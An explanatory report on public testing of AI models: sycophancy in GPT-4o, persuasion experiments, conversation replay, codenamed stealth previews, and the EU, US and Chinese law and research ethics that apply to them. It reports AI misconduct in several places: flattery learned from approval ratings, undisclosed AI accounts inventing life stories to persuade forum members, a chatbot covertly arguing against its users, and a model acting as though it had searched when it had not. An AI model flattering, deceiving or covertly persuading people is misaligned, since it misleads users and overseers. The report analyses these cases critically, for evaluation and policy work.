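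Part of the problem was that OpenAI used similar feedback to train and test the model. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company then judged the A/B test partly by the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to get good ratings will do well in such a test, whatever else it has learned.

Approval ratings also miss some harms because users give them before those harms appear. Someone who asks whether to quit their job and is told it's a brave decision may well press thumbs-up, but they won't find out whether the advice was good until months later. Hiding the brand would not have helped, because people also like flattery when they don't know which company's model produced it. Voters on Chatbot Arena make the same kind of immediate judgement.

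A simple staged test could have exposed the sycophancy in GPT-4o without involving any users. A tester could describe a quarrel between two flatmates twice, once from each side, and see whether the model tells both of them that they are right. But someone has to think of such a test, and OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy without including a check for it in the launch process.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout was complete, feedback and other signals from public use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The full release probably revealed what the A/B test had missed because far more people were using the model and could compare notes about it. This is an argument for large-scale public use, but the problem had already caused widespread harm by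 the time it was found.

### Persuasion studies with people who agreed to take part

The University of Zurich researchers argued that only people who don't know about an experiment can show how persuasive AI is in real life. Two papers from 2026 indicate how much researchers can learn from people who have agreed to take part.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three, participants rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Software randomly assigned each participant a human or AI partner. All participants gave informed consent, and an Oxford ethics committee approved the research, but the researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. The main paper doesn't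 mention a debriefing.

In the first experiment, AI moved opinions about 13 points more than a neutral chat did, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary recruits and 8.3 for elite debaters, including four world champions. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, while talking to a professional canvasser raised them by less than 7 pence.

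Because the researchers controlled the conversations, they could also investigate why the AI did better. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. This suggests that its advantage came mainly from the amount of information it provided. The Zurich experiment couldn't separate the effects of good arguments and invented life stories in this way.

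The researchers could also contact participants again to see whether the AI's effect on their opinions had faded, which deltas on Reddit can't show. They did so in September 2026, typically ten months after the early conversations and five months after the later ones. Among those who answered, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

These results come from people who had agreed to spend a quarter of an hour in an argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla studied the effect of a covertly persuasive chatbot in everyday use, where most conversations are about something else. They built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks to get used to the service, 3,160 people entered the main experiment.

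For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a chatbot with a secret instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot could do so at most once in a conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject came up naturally. Everyone else used the same service without the instruction. At the end, some of this second group had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, and all the other participants chatted about autumn.

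On the question of whether to pay every adult $1,500 a month, eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which was within the margin of error. The single open conversation moved it 21 points. A more sensitive scale that combined three questions detected a small covert effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics halfway through to create more opportunities. But even the people who did receive an argument shifted their views only about a fifth as much as those in the open conversation, so lack of exposure isn't the whole explanation. A sentence or two in passing is probably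 much less persuasive than a sustained discussion.

The participants knew they were using an AI, so the researchers hid only its instructions. People gave informed consent after learning how long the study would last, what it paid and that they might encounter persuasive information. Review boards at Yale and Columbia judged the study exempt from full review. The paper doesn't mention telling participants afterwards that their chatbot had been arguing against them. The researchers had a reason to wait while they were planning a second survey four weeks later. Once they cancelled it, they could have debriefed participants without affecting the results.

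AI accounts on r/changemyview could still have substantial influence despite the small covert effect. People who post there are asking for counterarguments, which gives an AI an opening every time and makes their situation closer to the 14-minute conversations than to a chat about dinner that briefly turns to economics. Studies with enrolled participants can probably measure quite well how persuasive an argument is to someone who wants to hear it, but not how other members react, whether moderators notice the account, or how its discovery affects the community's trust.

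Developers can answer some questions, such as which model is most persuasive, without a conversation between strangers. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two survey experiments with a combined sample of 19,145, and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. A developer can run the same kind of experiment before release to learn whether its next model is more persuasive than its rivals'.

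OpenAI's offline tests, which r/changemyview's moderators held up as the better alternative, don't involve posting on the forum. A model can write a reply to an old post, and recruited judges can compare it with members' original replies. This is a reasonable way to measure how strong an argument looks to an outsider. But the person who wrote the post isn't there to be persuaded or to answer back, and judges may admire an argument that would have annoyed that person. The method still uses members' posts without asking them, though it doesn't deceive anyone.

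### Replaying old conversations

Developers can use the same idea to look for misbehaviour in general. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes details that identify the user, deletes an answer from the older model and has the new model write a replacement. Other models then check the new answers for both known and unfamiliar problems. This tests the new model on varied, real requests without showing its answers to users.

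Williams and colleagues tested replay on about 1.3 million conversations, mainly by predicting how often GPT-5-series models would misbehave in 20 ways. They focused on kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. Where they could compare replay with a set of deliberately difficult prompts, replay predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases and the prompts did so in 54%. Replay would also have caught a new fault in GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search.

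Replay predicted exact rates less well. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, but for GPT-5.4 the researchers expected the calculator trick in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations and it appeared in 35.2. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, replay was on average no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. That assumption was hard to beat because many rates had hardly changed. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the real product, which OpenAI can probably fix.

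Other limits of replay are harder to remove. The new model writes only one answer, so replay can't show how a user would react to it or how the conversation would go after an hour. Old requests also don't include things that people will try only once a model can do them. OpenAI estimates that the rarest behaviour it can measure this way occurs about once in 200,000 messages. Replay also finds only what the checking models can recognise. It might have caught GPT-4o's flattery, which often shows in a single answer, but only if somebody had set the checking models to look for it.

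The work of coding agents is harder to replay because an agent opens files, runs programs and contacts other services. Letting an untested model do this on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent. The researchers instead had another model imitate the responses of those files and services, using 120,000 sessions from OpenAI's own staff. When the imitating model had enough background material, a model comparing its sessions with real ones picked the wrong one about half the time. A developer with records like these could learn much of what Z.ai learned from Ox Alpha's users without collecting any new code from strangers.

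Permission to use these conversations is fairly weak. OpenAI uses chats from people who allow it to use their data for improving models, a general setting that isn't informed consent to a particular study. Bystanders whose details appear in the chats haven't agreed to any use of them. But OpenAI already held the text, and replay doesn't send it to an unknown company, so replay adds much less risk than a stealth preview does.

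A newcomer without millions of old conversations has to find them elsewhere. One source is WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose creators gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for explicit permission to publish their chats anonymously. A stealth preview offers roughly the same exchange, except that its users don't know who they are dealing with. Using WildChat's older chats, Williams and colleagues made predictions that were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent ones. The predictions still identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time, which would be enough for a rough warning but hardly for a decision to launch.

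### Named previews and recruited blind panels

In a preview under the developer's own name, unlike in replay, people answer back, change their habits and keep using the model for weeks. After the GPT-4o affair, OpenAI planned an "alpha" phase for some models, letting interested users try them before launch and comment directly. These volunteers are likely to be keener and more expert than most users, so they may miss problems that affect people who trust a chatbot more. They will also know whose model they are judging, so a named preview can't remove brand bias. But it can do everything else that a stealth preview does for safety, and it lets people complain to the right company.

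To avoid brand bias, a developer can recruit a panel of people who agree to judge unnamed models on their own everyday tasks. If people really prefer the new model's answer 55% of the time, the developer needs only about 800 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting that preference. The developer can also measure the bias by showing the model's name to a random half of the panel and comparing the two halves' ratings. A codenamed preview removes the bias but cannot measure it, because nobody sees the name.

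Eight hundred comparisons would have less than a 1% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, but panels can be much bigger. Participants in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* held 202,521 conversations, enough for an 87% chance of at least one such failure. Software also alerted the researchers at once to sensitive or unsafe exchanges, so they were more likely to notice a failure than a company that waits for complaints.

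Each panel member received $4 for every week with at least ten conversations. These payments came to at most about $101,000 over the eight weeks, excluding surveys and computing, which is a small sum for a large AI company but a lot for a university laboratory. Payment also distorts behaviour somewhat, since some people held conversations only to reach ten that week. A free stealth preview avoids this problem, costs less per conversation, and brings publicity that a panel bound to secrecy can't provide.

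## What the law requires of anonymous public tests

The EU, the United States and China have no statute specifically on anonymous public tests. Developers have to work with rules written for product launches, chatbots, personal data, academic research and advertising. Several of these rules start to apply when a company places a model on the market or "deploys" it, and it is debatable whether a preview under a codename counts as either.

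This section applies the rules to two invented cases. In the first, an AI company offers a free coding model under a codename, through a gateway available in Europe and California. The company keeps users' prompts and withholds its own name, as Z.ai did with Ox Alpha. In the second, AI accounts pose as human members of a public forum and argue with people there, as in the Zurich experiment. Some of the rules below took effect only after that experiment ended.

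### When a free preview reaches the European market

Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, changed neither the exemption nor this limit, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

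Article 3 defines real-world testing narrowly, as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, partly to check that it conforms to the Act. A company that only wants to know whether programmers like its model could therefore argue that its preview is ordinary testing and exempt, even if thousands of programmers use it for their daily work. But the company has probably already placed the model on the market, in which case the argument fails.

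Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time in the EU, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity. The supply can be free. The European Commission (2025) notes in its guidelines on general-purpose models that a developer can do this through a programming interface, and the law firm Freshfields lists public catalogues and cloud services among the Commission's other examples. A listing on OpenRouter fits several of these examples. The supply is also hard to call non-commercial when users provide their data in exchange for access. The company therefore most likely places its model on the market on the day the preview opens, even if it reveals its name only later.

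The codename also makes it unclear who must comply with the Act. Its duties fall on the "provider", defined as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market "under its own name or trademark". Read literally, this definition excludes a company that withholds its name, so the company would have no duties. The gateway isn't covered either, since it neither developed the model nor had it developed. A court is unlikely to accept a reading that lets companies escape the Act by leaving their names off, and a codename works much like a trademark if users recognise it and the company later claims it. But the question is unsettled, because the Commission's guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

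The law is less clear on Arena's blind battles. A company that enters a codenamed variant on Arena may be placing its next product on the market months before the launch. The European Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model, so the variant and the finished product usually count as one. The Commission's *General FAQ* also counts integration into an application as one way of placing a model on the market, and the Act has no exception for evaluation by the public. The company could argue that a blind battle is different because visitors can't choose the model and see only a few of its answers.

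Once the model is on the market, its provider must document it for the AI Office (the Commission's AI supervisor), give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before the model goes on the market. Since 2 August 2026, less than three weeks before Ox Alpha appeared, the Commission has been able to fine providers who ignore these duties.

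Developers can complete most of the paperwork while testing a model under a codename, because it goes to officials or business partners. The public summary would identify them, because the Commission's template includes the provider's name. Developers of open models are exempt from some of the other duties, but only once they have made the weights public. Z.ai released the weights when the preview ended, so the exemption could hardly have covered the preview.

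A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a training run will exceed 10²⁵ calculations, sometimes before training is complete. The Commission may therefore know about a large model well before the public tests it under a codename.

### Whether a preview is a deployment in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website by the time it deploys a new one (DLA Piper, 2025). The report has to include the developer's website, a way to contact it and the model's release date. A developer can't publish this and stay anonymous, so whether the law allows an anonymous public test depends on whether the test counts as "deploying" the model.

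California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines "deploy" as to "make a frontier model available to a third party" to use, modify, copy, or combine with other software. The definition excludes making a model available "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

A developer could reasonably argue that a stealth preview falls under this exception because it is short and free, its announcement includes a request for feedback (as Quasar Alpha's did), and the user agreement mentions evaluation.

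The case against applying the exception to public previews is stronger. The exception fits a developer that gives its model to a safety institute or a few selected testers. The people who send trillions of tokens to a preview are fixing bugs and building software, and most of them never send in an evaluation. If studying how customers use a product counted as evaluation, almost every AI product would qualify, since companies study how all of them are used. Developers also use previews for publicity, which makes it harder to call evaluation the primary purpose.

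It is unclear whether the exception depends on the developer's purpose or the user's. This matters less on Arena, because visitors come to compare models and the developer wants their votes. The exception probably covers a codenamed model that appears only in battles, but probably not a stealth model that anyone can connect to a coding tool. No published decision appears to address either case.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the version the state legislature passed in June 2025, deploying a model included making it "foreseeably available to one or more third parties", except to evaluate it. The exception lacked California's words "primary purpose", so it arguably applied even when evaluation was only one of the developer's aims. But the governor signed the act on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, so the 2025 wording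 is a poor guide to what developers will face.

Many stealth models are too small for either law to cover, and GLM-5.3-Flash, the cheap model behind Ox Alpha, may well be one of them. California's AB 2013 has no size threshold. As the California Legislature summarised it when passing SB 53, a developer must post documentation about its training data on its own website before making a generative AI system publicly available to Californians. The law applies to free systems and has no exception for public evaluation. A developer could try to comply by posting the documentation under the model's codename, but anyone who found the page would know whose model it was. AB 2013 sets no penalty, so a case would probably have to rely on California's general unfair business practices law.

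### Personal data in the hands of an unnamed company

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no exception for previews, and the AI Act leaves it intact. The GDPR applies to companies outside the EU that offer services, even free ones, to people there. A company that decides for itself to keep and study prompts is a "controller", the party responsible for the processing. It must give people its identity and contact details when it collects data from them, or normally within a month if it obtained the data from somebody else.

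An anonymous developer can't do this for its users while it stays anonymous. It might not have to inform a customer whose name appears in a programmer's file, because the GDPR makes an exception when informing such people would take disproportionate effort. That exception doesn't cover data the company collects directly from its users. So a preview on Ox Alpha's terms is hard to reconcile with the GDPR when prompts contain users' personal data.

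Even if the developer receives scrambled codes instead of account names, the data can still be personal in its hands, because many prompts contain names that identify people. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice accepted that coded data can be non-personal for a recipient with no realistic way of identifying anyone. But it also held that whoever collects the data must still tell people about the recipient.

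The firm whose employee uses the model also has duties. If the anonymous company handles data on the firm's behalf, the two need a written contract, as The Next Web pointed out during the Ox Alpha preview. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, wrote in a 2024 opinion that a firm should have readily available the name and address of every company that processes data for it, including subcontractors. Sending data outside Europe usually requires further safeguards. These depend on the destination country, which the firm may not know either.

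The shop whose programmer sent a customer's email to a stealth model would be in a particularly awkward position if the customer asked who had received it. A privacy notice is allowed to list only categories of recipients, such as "software providers". But in a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that a person who asks is entitled to the recipients' actual identities, unless the controller can't identify them or the request is clearly unfounded or excessive. The shop can't identify the recipient, but only because it chose, or let its programmer choose, a service that concealed the recipient's identity. A regulator would probably have little sympathy, though the Court has not decided such a case.

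American law is less strict about naming the companies that receive data. California's privacy act entitles people to learn the categories of third parties that received their data from a larger business, but not each company's identity. A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 may cause more trouble for anonymous tests. It restricts or prohibits some transactions that give Chinese companies, among others, access to bulk sensitive data about Americans. For health or financial data, "bulk" starts at 10,000 people over 12 months, and the rule applies even if names are removed. A hospital supplier that lets a coding agent read its test database could quickly cross that threshold. The main prohibitions apply to those who act knowingly, which protects a firm that had no reason to suspect a Chinese provider. The gateway has less protection because it knows who the provider is.

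### Previews that Chinese companies offer only abroad

China's main rules for chatbots and similar services, the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Article 2 exempts companies that develop generative AI but don't offer it to the public in China. A Chinese company that previews a model only on a foreign gateway is therefore outside these measures, at least until it launches at home. It is less clear whether the measures apply if people in China also use the gateway. A company that neither advertises in China nor accepts Chinese accounts has a good argument that it isn't offering a service to the public there.

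China's Personal Information Protection Law may reach further. It covers personal data handled inside China, wherever the people concerned live, and requires whoever handles the data to give them its name and contact details. If a Chinese developer processes Europeans' prompts on servers in China, the law therefore appears to bar it from staying anonymous to them. The developer might avoid this by running the preview on servers elsewhere, which is another reason users need to know where the servers are.

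### Consent to tests of high-risk systems

The AI Act requires informed consent for some public tests, but only of high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, mark exams or assess loan applicants. Article 60 lets a developer test these systems on people before release if it submits a plan to the authorities, obtains their approval and registers the test. A test can last six months and be extended once, by up to six more. A developer that works with another company must give it all the information relevant to that company's decision to take part, according to the conditions reproduced by Hannes Snellman.

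People in the test must agree beforehand. SpringLex's *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* (2024) lists what they must be told first: the nature and objectives of the test, any inconvenience it may cause, how long the test will last, that they can leave at any time, how to ask for the system's decision about them to be reversed or disregarded, and how to contact the provider. A secret test of a hiring tool on real applicants could not meet these conditions.

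Registration under *Annex IX* of the Act also requires the provider's name and contact details. By default, only the authorities can see this entry, so a developer may keep its name from the general public during the test, but not from the authorities or, in practice, the participants.

The Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extended Article 60 to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and toys. It also allows member states to set up similar schemes for products such as cars and aircraft. Neither change affects a general chatbot or coding model.

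The amendments left an odd gap. Articles 60 and 61 have applied since August 2026, but the article that classifies systems as high-risk won't apply until December 2027 for systems such as hiring tools, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A developer could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. An authority could answer that Article 60 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which already exists. If the authority is right, a company currently needs consent to test a hiring tool on applicants, but can sell the same tool without meeting the Act's main safety requirements.

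### An undisclosed AI on a European forum

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know, by the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include bots on social networks among these systems. There is an exception for cases where it is obvious that people are dealing with AI, but it isn't obvious when an account describes its wife and her family's immigration history.

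Article 50 requires providers to disclose only that a system is an AI. They don't have to name the model or its developer, so the codenamed coding model easily complies if its listing and chat page make clear that it is an AI. The Commission would let providers omit the notice for code assistants open only to professional developers, but the provider of a free model open to everyone can't rely on that.

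The same article requires providers to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and to make sure people can check for them. The Commission excludes source code, but a coding model offered with its own chat page also writes explanations in prose. A developer that uses its normal watermark on an anonymous model could reveal its identity, because anyone with access to its detector could test the model's answers. A mark shared by several companies would avoid this.

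Article 50 doesn't cover messages that people write with an AI's help and send themselves. The Commission accepts human review as grounds for avoiding the duty only where humans properly review the text and are the main party to the conversation, and it warns against relying on the mere possibility of review. The people running the forum accounts might point out that a human checks every comment, as the Zurich researchers said they did, but a researcher who approves comments that software then posts under invented identities hardly meets those conditions.

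The research exemption in Article 2(6) offers a better defence. It covers systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. In a Commission example very close to the forum case, researchers build a system to test whether people can tell it from a human in spoken conversation, and they don't have to tell those people that it is an AI. Meta's Cicero, which was meant to pass as human among Diplomacy players, might have qualified under this reading if the rule had existed in 2022.

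It is unclear whether a Zurich-style experiment would qualify for the EU AI Act's research exemption. The Zurich researchers built their system for the study, but mostly from commercial models made for general use. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, keeps any "other AI system" used in research subject to the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The exemption probably applies if only the system as a whole must have been built for research, but probably doesn't if each component must have been.

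The Act gives a company less room than a university to secretly test its next chatbot on a forum, even if both deceive the same people in the same way, because the company also wants to improve a product. It would have to rely on the exemption for testing before market placement, which excludes real-world testing. The recital says that research must follow recognised ethical standards, but the Act leaves others to define and enforce them.

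The GDPR applies to researchers as well, and it is a bigger obstacle to profiling. Ethnicity and political opinions are specially protected data, so inferring them from someone's old comments normally requires explicit consent, unless a law permits it for research or the person has clearly made the information public. Someone who mentions their neighbourhood in one comment and a favourite candidate in another hasn't clearly made a political profile of themselves public.

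### Manipulation and the limits of the European ban

Article 5 bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

The forum accounts are deceptive enough to meet that part of the ban, but its other conditions are much harder to show. A forum member who changes their mind about tipping in restaurants has not made a harmful decision, and one who later feels betrayed has been hurt more by discovering the deception than by the decision. The ban would apply more clearly if an account posing as a recovered patient persuaded people to stop taking their medicine. An AI meant to sway votes in a referendum might also escape the ban, but the Act lists this use as high-risk,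 so a lawful test would need the informed consent described above.

The Omnibus added a ban that affects previews of image models. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may place on the EU market a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, unless it has reasonable safeguards against this. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Neither ban has an exception for codenames or free trials. A developer that tests an image model on the public and plans to add filters only at launch would be taking a serious legal risk.

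### Why American research rules seldom reach companies

The main US rules on research with people, known as the Common Rule, apply to research that a participating federal agency conducts or funds. They usually don't cover an experiment that a company pays for itself, however risky it is. Tests of drugs and medical devices have separate rules. Many universities choose to apply the Common Rule to all their studies.

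The definition of research excludes more tests, because it covers only systematic investigations "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A company that compares two chatbots to decide which to release can argue that it wants to improve a product, not contribute to science. That argument is less convincing if the company publishes a paper about the comparison.

Research partnerships between companies and universities can avoid university ethics review. Two of the researchers behind Facebook's 2012 mood experiment had ties to Cornell University. Cornell concluded that its review board didn't need to examine the study, because Facebook had run the experiment and Cornell's researchers had worked only with the results. A company and a university could easily divide the work in a similar way for a secret test of a chatbot.

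Even where the Common Rule applies, a review board can waive informed consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare, and the research would be impracticable without it. The board should also require a debriefing where appropriate. Whether a forum experiment qualified for a waiver would probably depend on whether seeking any form of consent was really impracticable. Brief, harmless behavioural experiments on adults can qualify for lighter requirements, but if they involve deception, participants must agree in advance that they may be misled. The persuasion studies with recruited volunteers could meet that condition, unlike experiments that use undisclosed forum accounts.

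Since 2002, Maryland law has required anyone who does research on people there to follow the federal rules, even when the federal government doesn't fund the research. After the mood experiment, the law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry argued that Facebook had broken this law, but the state brought no case. Any large forum has members in Maryland, so a company that secretly experiments on one takes some legal risk. The size of that risk is unclear because nobody has established whether the law applies to experiments run from another state.

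### Consumer protection and California's bot law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Deception generally means misleading reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. A listing that describes a model's developer as anonymous doesn't mislead anyone about the developer's identity. The FTC could much more easily act against a company that promises not to train on prompts and then does so, whether or not it uses a codename. An invented supplier such as Cypher Labs is an intermediate case, because a listing that presented the name as real could mislead firms that choose software by its maker.

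The FTC's powers are less useful against tests on a forum. They don't extend to most universities, and a false life story in an argument about immigration doesn't obviously affect anyone's choices as a consumer. The closest precedent is a case that the FTC and several states brought against the company behind the dating site Ashley Madison, partly because fake profiles of women, some run by software, had enticed men into buying memberships. The company paid $1.6 million to settle in 2016.

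California's bot law, in force since 2019, is similarly narrow, though its wording seems to fit the forum case. It forbids using a bot to communicate with someone in California with "intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity", but only if the bot's user also knowingly deceives that person about the content of the message in order to encourage a purchase or sale or influence a vote in an election. An account that argues about parenting or free will doesn't violate the law, but one that argues about a ballot measure shortly before an election might, if a prosecutor could show that its operators wanted to change votes and not only to measure opinions. Clearly disclosing that the account is a bot removes the liability.

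In California, using an undisclosed AI only to try to change people's minds about everyday moral questions probably breaks none of these laws. It would still break a forum's rules, and a platform may object where a regulator has no clear power, as Reddit did when it made legal demands after the Zurich experiment.

### Enforcement so far

No regulator appears to have brought a case over a codenamed preview or an undisclosed persuasion experiment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that, a year after the EU's bans on manipulation and other practices took effect, no authority had announced any action under them. Most of the other European duties became enforceable only in August 2026, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that anonymous tests are lawful.

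Anonymity also makes enforcement slower. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what data it collected and where it stored it, and within days ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. If the model had been anonymous, the authority would first have had to find out from the gateway which company to ask.

The Omnibus has created a similar problem in European procedure. It made the AI Office solely responsible for overseeing most AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to step in, but under the European Union's new rules the request must include the provider's name. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, whereas Ox Alpha's developer stayed anonymous for six days. The Office can still investigate afterwards, for up to five years, and can require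 companies to keep their records. If it finds a breach, it can fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. It must publish the provider's name with the decision.

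## What consent, disclosure and safety review the different tests need

People in these tests had very different chances to protect themselves.

| Test | What the tester hid | Who was exposed | What was at stake | Notice before | Disclosure after | Known review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ("Master") | That the player was an AI | Professional players | Reputation and confidence | None for most players | Within a week | None |
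| StarCraft II (AlphaStar) | Which opponent was the AI | Players who opted in | Rating points | Public announcement | Replays, after about three months | None |
| Diplomacy (Cicero) | That a game included an AI | 82 league players | Standing, trust and private messages | A general notice on the site | Yes, with a request for consent to publish | The site's operators took part |
| Bing in India | Which model answered and, it seems, that this was a test | People using a search engine | Abuse and bad advice | None known | Only after press questions | Reportedly went ahead without a joint board's approval |
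| Chatbot Arena | Model and developer | Voters and people named in their prompts | Personal data and fair rankings | General notice in the FAQ | Codename after the vote, developer not always | None known |
| r/changemyview | AI involvement, profiling and invented identities | Forum members | Trust, opinions and privacy | None | Moderators first, members weeks later | An ethics committee that could only advise |
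| OpenRouter (Ox Alpha) | Model and developer | Programmers, employers and bystanders | Code and personal data | A listing that called the developer anonymous | After six days | None known |

When a tester hides only a model's identity, a third party can hold the name, check it and enforce the promises that go with it. Ox Alpha's users could also choose a named model instead. A tester who hides an AI's involvement needs people's agreement beforehand, at least to the possibility of meeting one, because nobody else can decide for them whether to confide in a machine. Members of r/changemyview couldn't refuse because they didn't know an AI was involved.

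The harm a test could do is separate from how much it hides. Go players who unknowingly played against an AI knew less than a stealth model's users do, but that secret test did less damage than an unnamed company could do with a hospital's database. Whose agreement a tester needs should depend on what it hides, while the possible harm should determine how much safety review and data protection the test needs.

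### Consent as a right

On one view, people have a right not to be used without their agreement, even if it doesn't harm them. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* summarises a 2013 paper in which Stéphane Baele raised this objection to field experiments in development economics. Many of these trials never seek consent and so, in Kant's terms, treat people as means to the researchers' ends. The CMV Mod Team similarly wrote of the Reddit experiment that "even a properly designed study conducted in this way would be unethical".

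This view explains why people can reasonably complain about a test that did them no harm, but taken strictly it would rule out a lot of research that hardly anyone minds. According to *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research*, political scientists have run field experiments without consent since at least the mid-1920s, when one of them sent information about voter registration to randomly chosen districts of Chicago. That seems to have wronged no one, because a leaflet about registration is what it appears to be and the reader can throw it away. The right not to be used is most convincing when people are mistaken about what they are taking part in, as when an AI account persuades them partly because they believe its false claim to have survived a rape.

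### The exception for low-risk deception

Research ethics allows some deception if the risk is low, no honest method would answer the question, and the researcher debriefs people afterwards. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* advises researchers who plan deceptive tests to consider using a website they control instead of a social media platform. On their own site, they can ask for consent or, if that would spoil the result, debrief everyone at the end.

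People often find it hard to agree on what counts as low risk. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* (2026) tested advertisements on Meta's users without asking for their consent. Meta gave the researchers only totals, the advertisements involved no deception, and the researchers argued that any harm would be no greater than what people encounter in ordinary life. A review board at the University of California, Davis, decided that the project wasn't human research.

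The Zurich team could have made the ordinary-life argument too, since people lie to each other on Reddit every day. Straub and Burton (2025), in *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media*, ask whether researchers should treat deception by automated accounts as a normal part of being online. A researcher may accept it as normal, they point out, while the users in the study care more about consent, and a researcher who needs the data is poorly placed to settle that difference alone.

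Debriefing also has limits. Meta could contact all of Cicero's opponents, but researchers who test an AI on a public forum can't reach everyone who read its comments without replying. People who are debriefed can also withdraw their data more easily than they can undo a change of mind caused by the test.

### Whether it is inconsistent to object only to experiments

Companies and institutions often make changes without testing them. *Terracotta*, a paper on a tool for classroom research, notes that a teacher who tries a new method on a whole class is running a sort of uncontrolled experiment, with the same risk that pupils get something worse. KevinMD (2014) argues that nobody would have criticised Facebook's 2012 experiment on users' moods if the company had run it purely for internal purposes and published nothing. If so, people who accept untested changes but condemn tests are inconsistent,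 and they encourage companies to keep quiet about what they learn.

Meyer, Heck and colleagues looked for this inconsistency in 16 studies with 5,873 people (*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, 2019). Each participant read about one decision and rated how appropriate it was, from 1 to 5. In the first study, a hospital director wanted to remind doctors of precautions that prevent deadly infections. Some participants read that the director put the precautions on every doctor's badge, some that he put up posters in every treatment room, and some that he randomly assigned patients to one or the other. On average, participants rated the badges 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

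Meyer and colleagues also analysed participants' comments in four of the experiments. Of those who read about a randomised test, 18% complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about an untested policy made the same complaint. None of the descriptions mentioned consent. Meyer and colleagues concede that people can reasonably insist on consenting to an untested policy. They argue only that testing two acceptable policies is no worse than imposing one of them.

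Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) replied in *Experimentation Aversion* that comparing averages is misleading. For example, 30% of guests might be unable to eat a dessert with milk, and a different 30% unable to eat one with peanuts. If the host hands out the two desserts at random, 60% of the guests have a reason to object, even if none of them minds experiments.

Meyer and colleagues' figures fit this explanation in the seven scenarios that Dietvorst and colleagues reanalysed. In each, the share of people who objected to the experiment was no larger than, or nearly equal to, the sum of the shares who objected to the two policies. For driverless cars, 11.5% objected to one policy, 19% to the other and 28% to the experiment. Each participant had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate the score of each person's less favoured policy. These estimates averaged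 3.44, compared with 3.48 for the experiments.

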